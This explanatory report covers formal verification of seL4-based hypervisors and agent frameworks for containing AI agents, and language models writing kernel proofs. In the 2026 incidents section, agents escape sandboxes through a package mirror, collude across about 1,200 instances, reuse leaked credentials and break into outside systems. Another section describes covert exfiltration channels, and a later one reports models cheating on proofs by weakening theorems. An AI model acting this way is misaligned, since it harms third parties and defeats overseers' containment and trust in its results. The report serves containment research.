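The VMM is the part that malware in a guest can attack most directly, and an AI model has already found a memory error in a production VMM. seL4 limits the damage by giving each guest its own VMM. Bill Nguyen's VMM, which boots Windows on x86, shows why people are unlikely to verify VMMs soon. According to the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, Windows makes strict assumptions about its firmware, and developers can't read the Windows source code to find out what those assumptions are. The VMM has to satisfy them to run Windows, and it also depends on seL4's unproved hypervisor mode for x86.

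### How LionsOS divides up a device

LionsOS, the seL4-based operating system from UNSW, keeps most code out of the trusted part. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, explain how it handles a network packet:

1. The network card writes the packet into a shared data region.
2. The driver passes on a pointer to it. The data region isn't in the driver's address space, so the driver can't read the packet itself.
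3. A virtualiser reads the packet's header to find out which client should receive it.
4. A copier puts the packet into a region that only this client can read.
5. A library in the client deals with the network protocols.

Leaving out the copier would be faster, but then every client could read the others' incoming packets. That may be fine in a car where all the traffic is encrypted, but not for agents that belong to different customers.

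The LionsOS driver for one Arm board's network card has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. A second-year student wrote it less than 18 months after writing her first program. A complete LionsOS system for a shop's payment terminal needs about 3,100 lines of trusted code, not counting seL4, plus 66,000 lines of libraries that can't break isolation. In a single-core test on the Arm board, LionsOS handled a full gigabit per second and left about a third of the processor idle. Linux ran out of processor time at half that rate.

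A faulty network driver can still do some harm. The card must access every client's outgoing data to send it, so the IOMMU can't block that access. A hostile driver could make the card resend a guest's buffer or overwrite it with an incoming packet, although it couldn't touch the kernel or the guests' other memory. A hostile disk driver could return the wrong blocks. Guests can protect themselves by encrypting and authenticating their data, but they can't stop a driver from denying service.

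Rewriting every driver is impractical, so LionsOS can also run Linux drivers inside virtual machines. Heiser and colleagues report that wrapping a driver this way takes a few weeks for each class of device, and that their smallest driver virtual machine, for storage, needs 12 MB of memory.

Heiser and colleagues designed LionsOS for embedded systems whose components are known in advance, not for cloud servers. As of January 2025, its native storage drivers covered virtual disks and the memory-card controllers on two small boards. A server for AI sandboxes would need drivers for much faster storage.

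### Proofs about drivers

Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them, so engineers can verify them separately. The UNSW group is rewriting drivers and other components in Pancake, a low-level language it designed for verification, and translating them for Viper, an automatic prover. Sison reported in July 2026 that the group had finished part of this work on RISC-V and had been working on another part since 2024.

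However, most drivers already in use are written in C. Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois explains in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that his team verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system, instead of writing a new one, because its schedule and budget were tight. The team used CN, the C verification tool that others have applied to pKVM's memory allocator, to verify both the driver and a device model it had reconstructed from an Intel datasheet.

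The proof therefore depends on an accurate datasheet. This is a serious weakness because many driver bugs come from breaking the device's protocol, for example by sending commands in the wrong order. Liam Murphy's group at UNSW avoids datasheets by deriving specifications from the Serengeti chip's design and verifying Pancake drivers against them.

Proof assistants can handle existing C code too. In *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4*, Nicolae, Irofti and Leustean (2023) translated driver code into Isabelle/HOL automatically and proved that it matched the expected behaviour. At the seL4 summit, Daniel Neshyba-Rowe of Lewis & Clark College described a proof about UDP, a simple network protocol. Fast network code often reaches the same memory through pointers of different types, so his team had to analyse the overlaps by hand and rewrite some of the code.

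A verified UDP library matters less for isolation than a verified virtualiser, because on LionsOS a bug in the library harms only the guest or program that uses it, while a bug in the virtualiser can send one guest's packets to another. Heiser and colleagues have used the model checker SPIN to prove that their models of LionsOS components never deadlock (never all end up waiting for each other). This helps keep the system running, but it doesn't show that data reaches the right guest.

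### Booting and handing out memory

seL4's start-up code works out what memory and devices the machine has and creates the first capabilities. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality points out that this code doesn't fit modern servers well. On x86 the kernel expects to start in 32-bit mode, but server firmware has already switched the processor to 64-bit mode. On Arm it reads the machine's memory layout from a file at compile time, whereas Arm servers only report theirs when they start.

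Schwyn wants to move these decisions into the separate pre-boot program that he also proposes for multikernels. This would make the verified kernel's starting state easier to specify. But the operator would still have to trust the pre-boot program. If it listed the kernel's own memory as free, user programs could get capabilities for that memory, and the proof's assumptions would be false from the beginning.

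seL4 gives the first user process capabilities for all the free memory. If this process, acting as the resource manager, mistakenly gives guests A and B capabilities for the same page, both can read and write it. seL4's integrity theorem still holds, because it only guarantees that programs stay within the rights they have. seL4 therefore does not confine a faulty resource manager the way it confines a faulty driver.

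For a fixed set of components, developers can use seL4's verified initialiser, which creates exactly the layout they describe. But a service that continually starts and stops sandboxes needs a manager that keeps working after startup. Heiser suggests limiting the risk by having the first process split the memory among several independent managers, whose subsystems can interact only through channels that process sets up. If each customer had one of these subsystems, a bug in its manager would affect only that customer's guests. The first process would then have much less to do, which should make it easier to verify.

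Carrels, the UNSW prototype for containers that are created and removed at runtime, extends LionsOS. It added little overhead in preliminary tests, but it has no proof yet. In separate work, its developer, Guangtao Zhu, found that memory allocation on seL4 is slow if a manager handles capabilities during every request, so he prepares the capabilities in advance. This probably makes the manager's bookkeeping harder to verify.

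Orchestration software decides which sandbox starts on which machine and doesn't need direct control of memory. It could request each new guest through a small manager that checks the request, as SeKVM's core does with proposals from Linux. The orchestrator could still start the wrong program or give a sandbox someone else's password, and the kernel's proof wouldn't prevent either.

### GPUs

A sandbox that trains or runs models usually needs a GPU, which is very difficult to verify. The AMD graphics drivers in Linux have more than 500 times as many lines of code as seL4. Nvidia keeps the source code for parts of its drivers and firmware closed, so outsiders can't verify it.

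LionsOS can use a Linux GPU driver running in a separate virtual machine, but this is weak evidence that the approach would work for AI workloads. The setup Heiser and colleagues describe runs on a small single-board computer and gives access only to a framebuffer, the memory that holds the image shown on a screen.

A verified kernel can't keep guests' data apart inside a GPU they share. The IOMMU controls which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach, but a data-centre GPU also has its own memory, which the driver and firmware divide among the guests. The toy hypervisor's problem with the unerased page can recur here. If B stores a model's weights in GPU memory and the driver later gives that memory to A without clearing it, A can read the weights. The kernel's theorem remains true because its model doesn't include the GPU's memory.

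Assigning a whole GPU to one guest avoids much of this problem. The guest runs the driver itself, and the IOMMU keeps the GPU out of other guests' memory, so a flaw in the driver mainly harms that guest. The operator still has to clear the GPU before the next guest uses it and make sure the previous guest didn't leave modified firmware behind. Direct links between GPUs need their own restrictions because data on them may not pass through the IOMMU.

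Direct assignment is expensive if a guest uses its GPU only part of the time. Operators can instead keep the GPU on another machine and let the sandbox send it requests over the network. This removes the driver from the sandbox's machine, but the service that accepts the requests has to isolate customers from each other.

### The gap between the kernel and its users

Even if engineers verified every LionsOS component, they would still have to connect those proofs to the kernel's proofs. Sison argues that this isn't possible yet, because seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users".

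The difficulty comes from calls that wait. A LionsOS component typically runs in a loop that calls seL4_Recv to wait for the next signal. To verify the component, engineers assume a Hoare triple

{P} seL4_Recv {Q},

where Q might require that the call reports the signal that actually arrived. The kernel's existing proof describes one entry into the kernel at a time. If no signal is waiting when component A makes the call, the kernel suspends A and runs another program. A continues only after some component B sends a signal. By then the kernel may have handled any number of other calls and interrupts, and the triple has to hold across all of them. Sison calls this an unsolved problem, to the best of his group's knowledge, when a call waits for another process.

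His group starts by defining ks(A, s), the part of the kernel's state s that matters to A, including its capabilities, memory mappings and pending signals. If an unrelated program's call takes the system from s to s′, the proof should show that

ks(A, s′) = ks(A, s).

This is plausible because other programs in a LionsOS system shouldn't have the capabilities to change most of ks(A, s). The group also has to prove that the changes A is waiting for do happen. By July 2026 it had shown that the kernel's receive operation returns the expected result if a signal is pending, and correctly records that A is waiting if there is none. It was still combining such results into a proof about the whole sequence.

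The gap affects proofs about the programs that operators have to trust on top of seL4, such as virtualisers. It doesn't weaken seL4's isolation theorems. O'Hanley's driver proof has a similar gap because his team replaced the seL4 calls with stand-ins with minimal specifications.

### Where verified systems have failed

Mistakes at such boundaries have caused bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it with faulty network traffic and disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

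| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | the specification didn't guarantee that each request takes effect only once |

The study found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite more than eight months of work that included a specific search for them. Mature unverified systems had many known protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the code they covered.

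A bug in Verdi shows how an attacker could get around such a proof. If a client put a line break in the name of a stored item, the server treated the text after it as a separate command, and later requests returned the wrong items. The verified code handled each command correctly, but the unverified code in front of it had passed on an unintended command. Malware in a sandbox could try the same attack on a VMM or virtualiser.

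Chapar's bugs came partly from code that assumed a reliable network, although its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could replace new data with old data.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the provers, so their results are no evidence that those parts are safe. But the results do suggest testing the interface code first. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and a toolkit the researchers built to test the unverified parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

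## What an AI can still do through permitted channels

Even if engineers verified every component of a sandbox and the hardware worked perfectly, the sandbox would still have to let some information in and out, because an agent without connections can't do much useful work. An isolation proof takes the permitted connections as given and shows that information flows only along them, but it doesn't show whether that information is harmful.

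Operating-system designers distinguish policy, the rules for who may do what, from mechanism, the code that enforces them. Kernel proofs cover the mechanism. On seL4, developers set the policy by handing out capabilities, and the proofs still hold if one of those capabilities lets an agent read the company's passwords.

### An agent with two connections

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in its own virtual machine, with perfect memory isolation and no timing channels. The virtual machine has two connections. One is to a package mirror, an internal server that downloads software libraries from the internet and keeps copies for the company's agents. The other is to a code-review tool, where the agent proposes changes and a reviewer decides whether to merge them into the company's product.

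If x → y means that x may send information to y, and ↔ means both directions, the policy is

A ↔ M, B ↔ M, M ↔ internet, A ↔ R, R → product,

where B is another agent. A has no direct connection to B or the internet. But under intransitive noninterference, A may affect both through M. The theorem would therefore remain true if any of these things happened:

- A installs a library that contains malware.
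- A encodes a secret in its choice of libraries. A request for one of 1,024 libraries carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough for a 256-bit key.
- A leaves messages for B in records that M shares between its users.
- A sends so many requests that M stops working for everyone.
- A exploits a flaw in M and uses M's internet connection.
- A submits a patch with a hidden vulnerability. After the merge, the code runs outside the sandbox with the product's rights.
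- A misleads the reviewer with a false explanation or, if the reviewer is a language model, with instructions hidden in the code.

The company can shorten this list by changing the policy. It could copy approved libraries into the virtual machine before A starts and then remove the connection to M. An approved library might still contain malware, but A could no longer send anything through M. The connection to R has to stay because the company runs A to get the code it writes.

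### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company let them install software through a package mirror that did have access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in the mirror to reach the internet. They then used login credentials that other people had exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers.

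The mirror also connected the agents to each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could use the main message board with only the permissions for installing packages, and the mirror's developers apparently hadn't designed it to keep users apart.

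Two agents also took control of the virtual machine around their own sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it went through the mirror. A hypervisor is meant to contain a virtual machine even when an agent controls it, and OpenAI reports no hypervisor breach.

During the same attack, agents ran code in a container that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the customer had left its sandboxes open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

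On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, which OpenAI treats as separate from the Hugging Face attack. In this case an isolation boundary did fail, because the agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and control its host machine. A verified hypervisor could probably have stopped the escape if OpenAI had run the container in its own virtual machine. But the same day, agents in another run used key material left from earlier activity to regain administrator access to the mirror. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the agents could have reached the cluster without the kernel flaw.

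Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A configuration error had left test machines connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models that they had no access. The models broke into the systems of three organisations, and one model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but an outside review was still at the planning stage. This distinction matters little for hypervisors, because the models went out through an open connection.

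In two more cases, developers had deliberately given agents internet access. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents had open internet access but no explicit rules for using it. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in these tests, one involving an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes the other case, in which OpenAI agents posted messages on a public wiki from an environment that should have let them read the internet but not write to it.

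| Incident | Layer at fault | Would a verified hypervisor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | network filtering, credentials | no |
| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster | Linux kernel under a container, credentials | unclear |
| Anthropic's three incidents | configuration | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's tests | configuration, credentials | no |
| Messages on a public wiki | network filtering | no |

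A verified hypervisor would have made no difference in six of these seven incidents, and the reports don't give enough information to be sure about the seventh. But this is weak evidence that ordinary hypervisors are strong enough, because the agents had easier ways out. As developers close those, the hypervisor becomes a more attractive target.

OpenAI responded by changing both mechanism and policy. It required a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected environment, removed the package mirror from that environment, and prohibited high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access. In the example above, transitive access is the path A → M → internet. A program can easily search a policy for such paths, but only if someone has listed every service that forwards data.

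### Guillotine

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) had already proposed a much more drastic sandbox for models that could threaten humanity. It would confine the model itself, whereas the sandboxes discussed so far confine the commands an agent runs, while the language model usually runs elsewhere.

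Guillotine needs a new kind of processor. Some cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor, which has its own caches and memory. No wire connects the model's cores to that memory, so Guillotine doesn't need stage-2 translation. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect or change its memory and registers, and cut its power. It can also stop the model from creating new executable code.

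The model can't use any device directly, including a GPU. It writes each request into shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and carries it out if it is "reasonable". The hypervisor can record all this traffic, along with the model's internal states, for a misbehaviour detector.

The detector or human administrators can then move the model between six levels of isolation:

1. The model may use all its permitted connections.
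2. The hypervisor restricts some connections or records more of the traffic.
3. The model loses every connection but stays powered on, so that people can examine it.
4. All the cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables.
5. The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. The system destroys the hardware, for example by fire or flooding.

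Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the AI's isolation, but loosening it takes five. A manipulative AI would therefore have to win over five administrators to get more freedom. It would also need five to prevent tighter isolation, because if it won over only four, the other three could still impose it. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

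Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying the hypervisor's software and cite seL4 and mC2 as precedents. This seems feasible, since the software wouldn't need to schedule guests or share a core with them. They report no prototype, however, so nobody knows how much sending every GPU request through another core would slow a model down.

The bigger problem is deciding what counts as "reasonable". Mickens and colleagues treat the misbehaviour detector as a black box, even though it belongs to Guillotine's trusted computing base. A verified hypervisor would correctly carry out the detector's verdict even if the verdict was wrong. People also have to act on warnings. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

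Guillotine hypervisors would also refuse to connect to each other, so that models can't improve themselves collectively. That rule wouldn't have separated OpenAI's 1,200 agents, which communicated through a server they all had permission to use.

### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) try to make the policy part of the proof. They verify the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file. The proof models the AI as an unconstrained oracle, a procedure that may return any action. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, this is a procedure without a body. The prover has to consider every value the procedure could return, so the result doesn't depend on the AI's training or intentions.

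The actions are typed, meaning the framework accepts only a fixed set of forms. Moon and Varshney's example is PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, which they model with four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

In general, a policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a single step. The framework is in state s, the AI chooses action a, the framework produces an external event e, and the new state is s′. If the framework rejects the action, e is an event with no external effect. The theorem has three premises:

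1. In an abstract model of the framework, every step satisfies the model's policy Π_M, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The framework refines the model. Their starting states match, and every step of the framework has a matching step in the model with the same action and a related event.
3. If a step of the model satisfies Π_M, the matching step of the framework satisfies the real policy Π_I.

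Then, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that any AI could choose,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every i.

The proof uses the forward simulation from the toy hypervisor, with an AI in place of the guests. Each step of the framework has a matching step in the model that satisfies Π_M, so by the third premise the framework step satisfies Π_I.

The mechanised proof consists of six Dafny modules. Moon and Varshney don't give its length in lines, but Dafny checked each path through their two test programs in at most 2.5 seconds. The proof covers a very small framework, and Moon and Varshney describe larger ones, with dozens of action types, as the real engineering test.

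The guarantee depends on a condition called effect exclusivity, which means the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework's typed actions. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem doesn't cover that connection. Users must also trust the policy, the code that turns the model's text into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The theorem applies to a mathematical description of the framework, and no proof connects this description to the running Python program's timing, concurrency or hardware.

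Policies can fail too. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. One test program read documents from an approved list, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In a comparison run where the AI could see the program's code, the AI left the tool-call field empty. The specification required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, which was true because none were recorded, and it did not restrict which documents the program read. The specification still passed all three of the project's quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

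Since Π applies to one run at a time, it can't express confidentiality, which requires comparing two runs. Moon and Varshney include the theft of model weights among the threats their method covers, but a rule about destinations only stops the agent from sending data to unapproved ones, so the agent could still hide the data in a permitted message.

For coding agents, the most important limitation is the shell. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework lets an agent run arbitrary commands, its guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on those commands. OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents a shell, which most coding agents need. A verified framework could ensure that commands run only inside a particular virtual machine, and the hypervisor would then have to contain them.

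The two kinds of proof therefore complement each other. A verified hypervisor can block routes around the framework, which supports effect exclusivity, and a verified framework can narrow the connections the hypervisor must permit. Moon and Varshney rank sandboxing below their own method because operators audit sandboxes rather than verify them. That is true of the products they name, such as Docker and Firecracker, but not of seL4.

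### The argument over provable safety

Both proposals belong to an older debate. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people can control very capable AI only if it provably meets requirements set by humans. An AI cannot do something mathematically impossible, however intelligent it is. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI search for the proof and check the result with a small, trusted program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general scheme that combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification within that model.

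Critics object that nobody can define harm in the world precisely enough for a proof. To prove that a patch won't hurt customers, engineers would need to model how customers will use the product and who might attack it. To prove that an agent's explanation doesn't manipulate the reviewer, they would need to model the reviewer's mind. Neither proposal solves this. Moon and Varshney exclude manipulation and deception from their method's scope, and Mickens and colleagues leave the definition of "rogue AI behavior" to the detector.

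The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that proofs can show sandboxes are isolated from each other. "Guest A cannot read guest B's memory" is a statement about page tables and memory contents, so engineers can specify it without a theory of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument works well for this claim, as long as the hardware matches the proof's model.

Many rules about permitted channels are also easy to specify. The company in the example could require that A requests only libraries on a fixed list, never writes to the mirror, and makes at most 100 requests a day. With 1,024 libraries on the list, A's choices could carry at most 1,000 bits a day, not counting what it might signal through the timing of its requests. The rule broken in Anthropic's incidents, that the test machines have no internet access, was even simpler. The difficulty there was making sure the real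 configuration matched the rule, which automated checks can help with.

The objection is strongest for the code-review tool. A proof might show that a patch meets a precise specification, such as never writing outside its own memory, but someone still has to judge whether the specification covers everything that could go wrong once the code runs in the product.

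## Language models tested on existing kernel proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed letting an untrusted AI search for proofs that a small program then checks. This idea is easy to try on a verified kernel. Researchers take a theorem that has already been proved, delete the proof, and give a language model the theorem with its context, which includes definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems that the proof can use). The model succeeds if the checker accepts its proof.

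### Wrong proofs and wrong theorems

A wrong proof does little harm because Isabelle's kernel rejects it. The model can then try again, so it can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. With Verus, catching a wrong proof also depends on Verus and its solver being correct.

A wrong theorem is more dangerous. Suppose a model has to prove that the toy hypervisor's map call preserves the ownership invariant, and it adds the precondition p = 2. The checker would accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer cover the other pages. Yang and colleagues found that models cheated by changing preconditions or postconditions, or by telling Verus to assume what they were supposed to prove. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated in 14% of proof tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7% and GPT-5 in 2%. When the researchers had the models run a program that detects such changes, the rate fell below 1.5% for all of them.

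People also write wrong theorems, and failed proofs can expose the false ones. Atmosphere's developers had stated that removing the first element of a list leaves a list that doesn't contain that element, which is false for [1, 1]. After several failed attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found this counterexample and added the condition that the list has no duplicates. It questioned five lemmas in the same file, and human experts agreed with it about all five. But a theorem that is true but too weak can still be proved, so a person has to notice the problem.

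### Searching for a seL4 proof one step at a time

An Isabelle proof is a series of commands. After each one, Isabelle displays the proof state, which lists the goals that remain. One seL4 theorem states that swapping the capabilities in two slots leaves no dangling pointers. The human-written proof expands the definition of the swap and then applies two standard commands repeatedly until no goals remain. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove this theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. The models misused seL4's command for computing weakest preconditions and cited lemmas that don't exist.

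The researchers' own system uses a much smaller model, which proposes one command at a time. To train it, they replayed existing seL4 proofs and recorded the proof state before each command. This turned 26,081 theorems into 181,887 training examples. The system then searches for new proofs as follows:

1. It selects up to five unexplored proof states with the highest scores.
2. For each state, the model proposes 128 possible next commands.
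3. Isabelle runs them. If a command leaves no goals, the proof is complete.
4. The system repairs rejected commands. If a command cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system tries lemmas with similar names. If the command itself doesn't work, it tries the same lemmas with 12 common commands.
5. It discards duplicate states and states with a false goal, which it detects with Isabelle's counterexample finders, QuickCheck and Nitpick.
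6. It scores the remaining states and returns to step 1.

False goals arise when a valid command replaces a true goal with a stronger, false one. In the toy hypervisor, the goal that no page is in both guests' tables would follow if B's table were empty. B's table isn't empty, so time spent trying to prove that it is would be wasted. For one theorem about signed overflow, the model proposed 8,445 commands. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the rest led to states with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 worth exploring.

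The score of a state is the average log probability that the model gave to the L commands leading there:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L.

A path of two commands with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores −1.15, while a path of three commands with probability 0.4 each scores −0.92, so the search explores the longer path first. Without the division by L, it would explore the shorter path first, and long proofs would be at a disadvantage.

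If the search fails, the system passes its 16 best states to Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that sends goals to external provers. Sledgehammer can sometimes finish a proof it couldn't have found from the beginning, because the search has simplified the goal.

He and colleagues tested the system on FVEL, a benchmark of seL4 theorems. With Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, it proved 77.6% of the theorems in the three evaluation sets that were still valid. (The paper's counts of 2,167 solved and 692 unsolved give 75.8%.) Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. FVEL's original method, which trains a similar model to write whole proofs, proved 7.8%, and an earlier system called Selene proved 5.6% with GPT-4o.

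Most of the gain comes from combining the training with the search. Mistral-7B, using the same search, proved nothing before training. After training, it proved 59.8% without Sledgehammer. Counterexamples saved time but didn't directly raise the success rate.

The system found 58% of its successful proofs within ten minutes and 81% within two hours. The other 19% apparently took longer than the two-hour limit that He and colleagues report for every method, so the baselines may have had less time than the system.

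Success falls sharply as proofs get longer. The system proved around 20% of 393 theorems whose human proofs have more than ten lines. All the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. This is a better guide to the labour saved than the 77.6% figure, because the unproved theorems tend to have longer proofs.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 79.8% of proof-writing effort if an engineer wrote the first part of each proof. But this figure weights one-line and fifty-line proofs equally. Even when given the first 90% of the human proof, the system failed to finish 14% of the theorems.

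Many of the errors came from invented lemmas. He and colleagues analysed 7.77 million commands from failed searches on one evaluation set. Isabelle rejected about 70% of them, and about 60% of the errors involved facts that weren't available. Some searches failed because of flaws in the benchmark. In 23 of the 241 failed searches, the theorem had a counterexample, probably because an assumption was lost when FVEL's developers extracted the theorem from its original proof.

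### Two other methods on seL4

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, a system that writes a whole proof at once, without feedback from Isabelle after each command. Its developers first used a model to explain about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write proofs with an explanation after every command, so that it would learn how commands change the proof state.

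AutoReal proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.7%) with up to 256 attempts each, and 37.1% with five attempts. The theorems come from ten files, one for each category of seL4 proof. AutoReal proved 43% of the theorems in the confidentiality file but only 28% in the file that connects the design to the C code.

For each theorem, AutoReal also received the lemmas and definitions that the human proof had used. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 24 without this context and 57 with it. An engineer proving a new theorem wouldn't have a finished proof to take these lemmas and definitions from.

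*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no training. The system searches the seL4 repository for proofs whose states changed in a similar way, even if they deal with different parts of the kernel. It removes the lemma names and shows the model only the pattern, such as "expand a definition, then simplify". A separate search collects lemma names that are valid at that point. The model proposes several next steps, Isabelle runs them, and the system continues from the best results.

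Ahn and colleagues tested PROMISE on 223 theorems at three levels. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it solved 77 of 100 at the first level, 36 of 100 at the second and 7 of 23 at the third. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 125 of the 200 theorems in the first two levels, but the newer GPT-4.1 solved only 102. The researchers suspect that their detailed prompt kept GPT-4.1 from using better strategies of its own.

### Coding agents on verified Rust systems

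Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger models. Their benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, has 849 tasks from eight Rust projects that people had verified with Verus. The Atmosphere microkernel supplies 157 of the tasks, and NRKernel supplies 204, mostly about page tables. In each task, the model gets a file, 947 lines long on average, and has to prove one function or lemma in it. The file also contains everything the proof depends on, including the statements of helper lemmas but not their proofs.

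The researchers compared two designs. In the free design, a general coding agent receives a short prompt, Verus, its standard library and the program that detects cheating. In the guided design, a planner uses Verus's error messages to choose a specialised procedure, for example for induction or arithmetic. Fixed rules then determine whether the result is kept. Each cell below gives the free design's success rate, then the guided design's.

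| Model | All 849 tasks | Atmosphere | NRKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% / 41% | 9% / 37% | 14% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 50% / 55% | 43% / 45% | 39% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% / 58% | 62% / 54% | 55% / 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% / 67% | 83% / 62% | 74% / 60% |

Guidance helped the weaker models partly because they struggled with the language. In the free design, 38% of o4-mini's final proofs contained syntax errors, compared with 0.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The guided design's small steps hindered Sonnet 4.5. In one task it needed ten steps and exceeded the 20-minute limit, while in the free design it finished within three tries and 2.5 minutes. The free design cost more, at $5.61 per task for Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.47 for the guided design.

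Sonnet 4.5 also completed proofs for 23 of 25 Atmosphere functions whose proofs the developers hadn't finished. The developers had written partial proofs for 17 of the 25. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of those 17 when given the partial proofs, but only 6 when it started from scratch.

Sonnet 4.5 did worst on a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, where it solved 37% of the tasks. Many of the proofs it failed to complete needed a stronger invariant than the one to be proved, like the ownership property in the toy hypervisor, and it often couldn't find one.

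Sonnet 4.5 also performed poorly where NRKernel's developers had hidden definitions to keep the proof manageable. It often generated claims that it needed these definitions, although the available lemmas were enough.

### Repairing proofs about concurrent code

VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out some Verus features that developers use for low-level concurrent code. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around these features, with code for locks, queues and memory allocation.

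Some tasks concerned atomic operations, which other cores can't interrupt, such as taking a ticket from a ticket lock. The proof must record what each operation does to the lock's abstract state, for example that the core now holds ticket 7. The researchers deleted these records and asked agents to restore them. In other tasks, agents had to prove that a step of a protocol preserves its invariants.

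Four coding agents using GPT-5.6 Luna each solved 56 to 64 of the 75 tasks (75–85%). In a harder version, the researchers deleted all the selected proofs in a module at once, and the agents completed only 5 to 8 of 17 modules (29–47%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved five of the seven single tasks that every agent had failed, but only one of the seven unsolved modules.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. The numbers don't clearly show this, because an agent that is fairly good at single repairs will often fail at least one of several. The modules have about four gaps each. If an agent filled each gap with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it would fill all four in

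0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of cases, which is within the observed range. The agents also had 20 minutes for a whole module, the same as for a single task.

### What the scores measure

The results below come from different theorems, with different amounts of help, so they don't rank the systems.

| Source | Model | Tasks | Solved | Comparable with other rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, trained on seL4 | FVEL evaluation sets | 77.6% | no, only with baselines on the same theorems |
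| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on seL4 | 660 seL4 theorems | 51.7% | no, lemmas from the human proof supplied |
| Ahn and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no extra training | 223 seL4 theorems | 53.8% | no, different selection of theorems |
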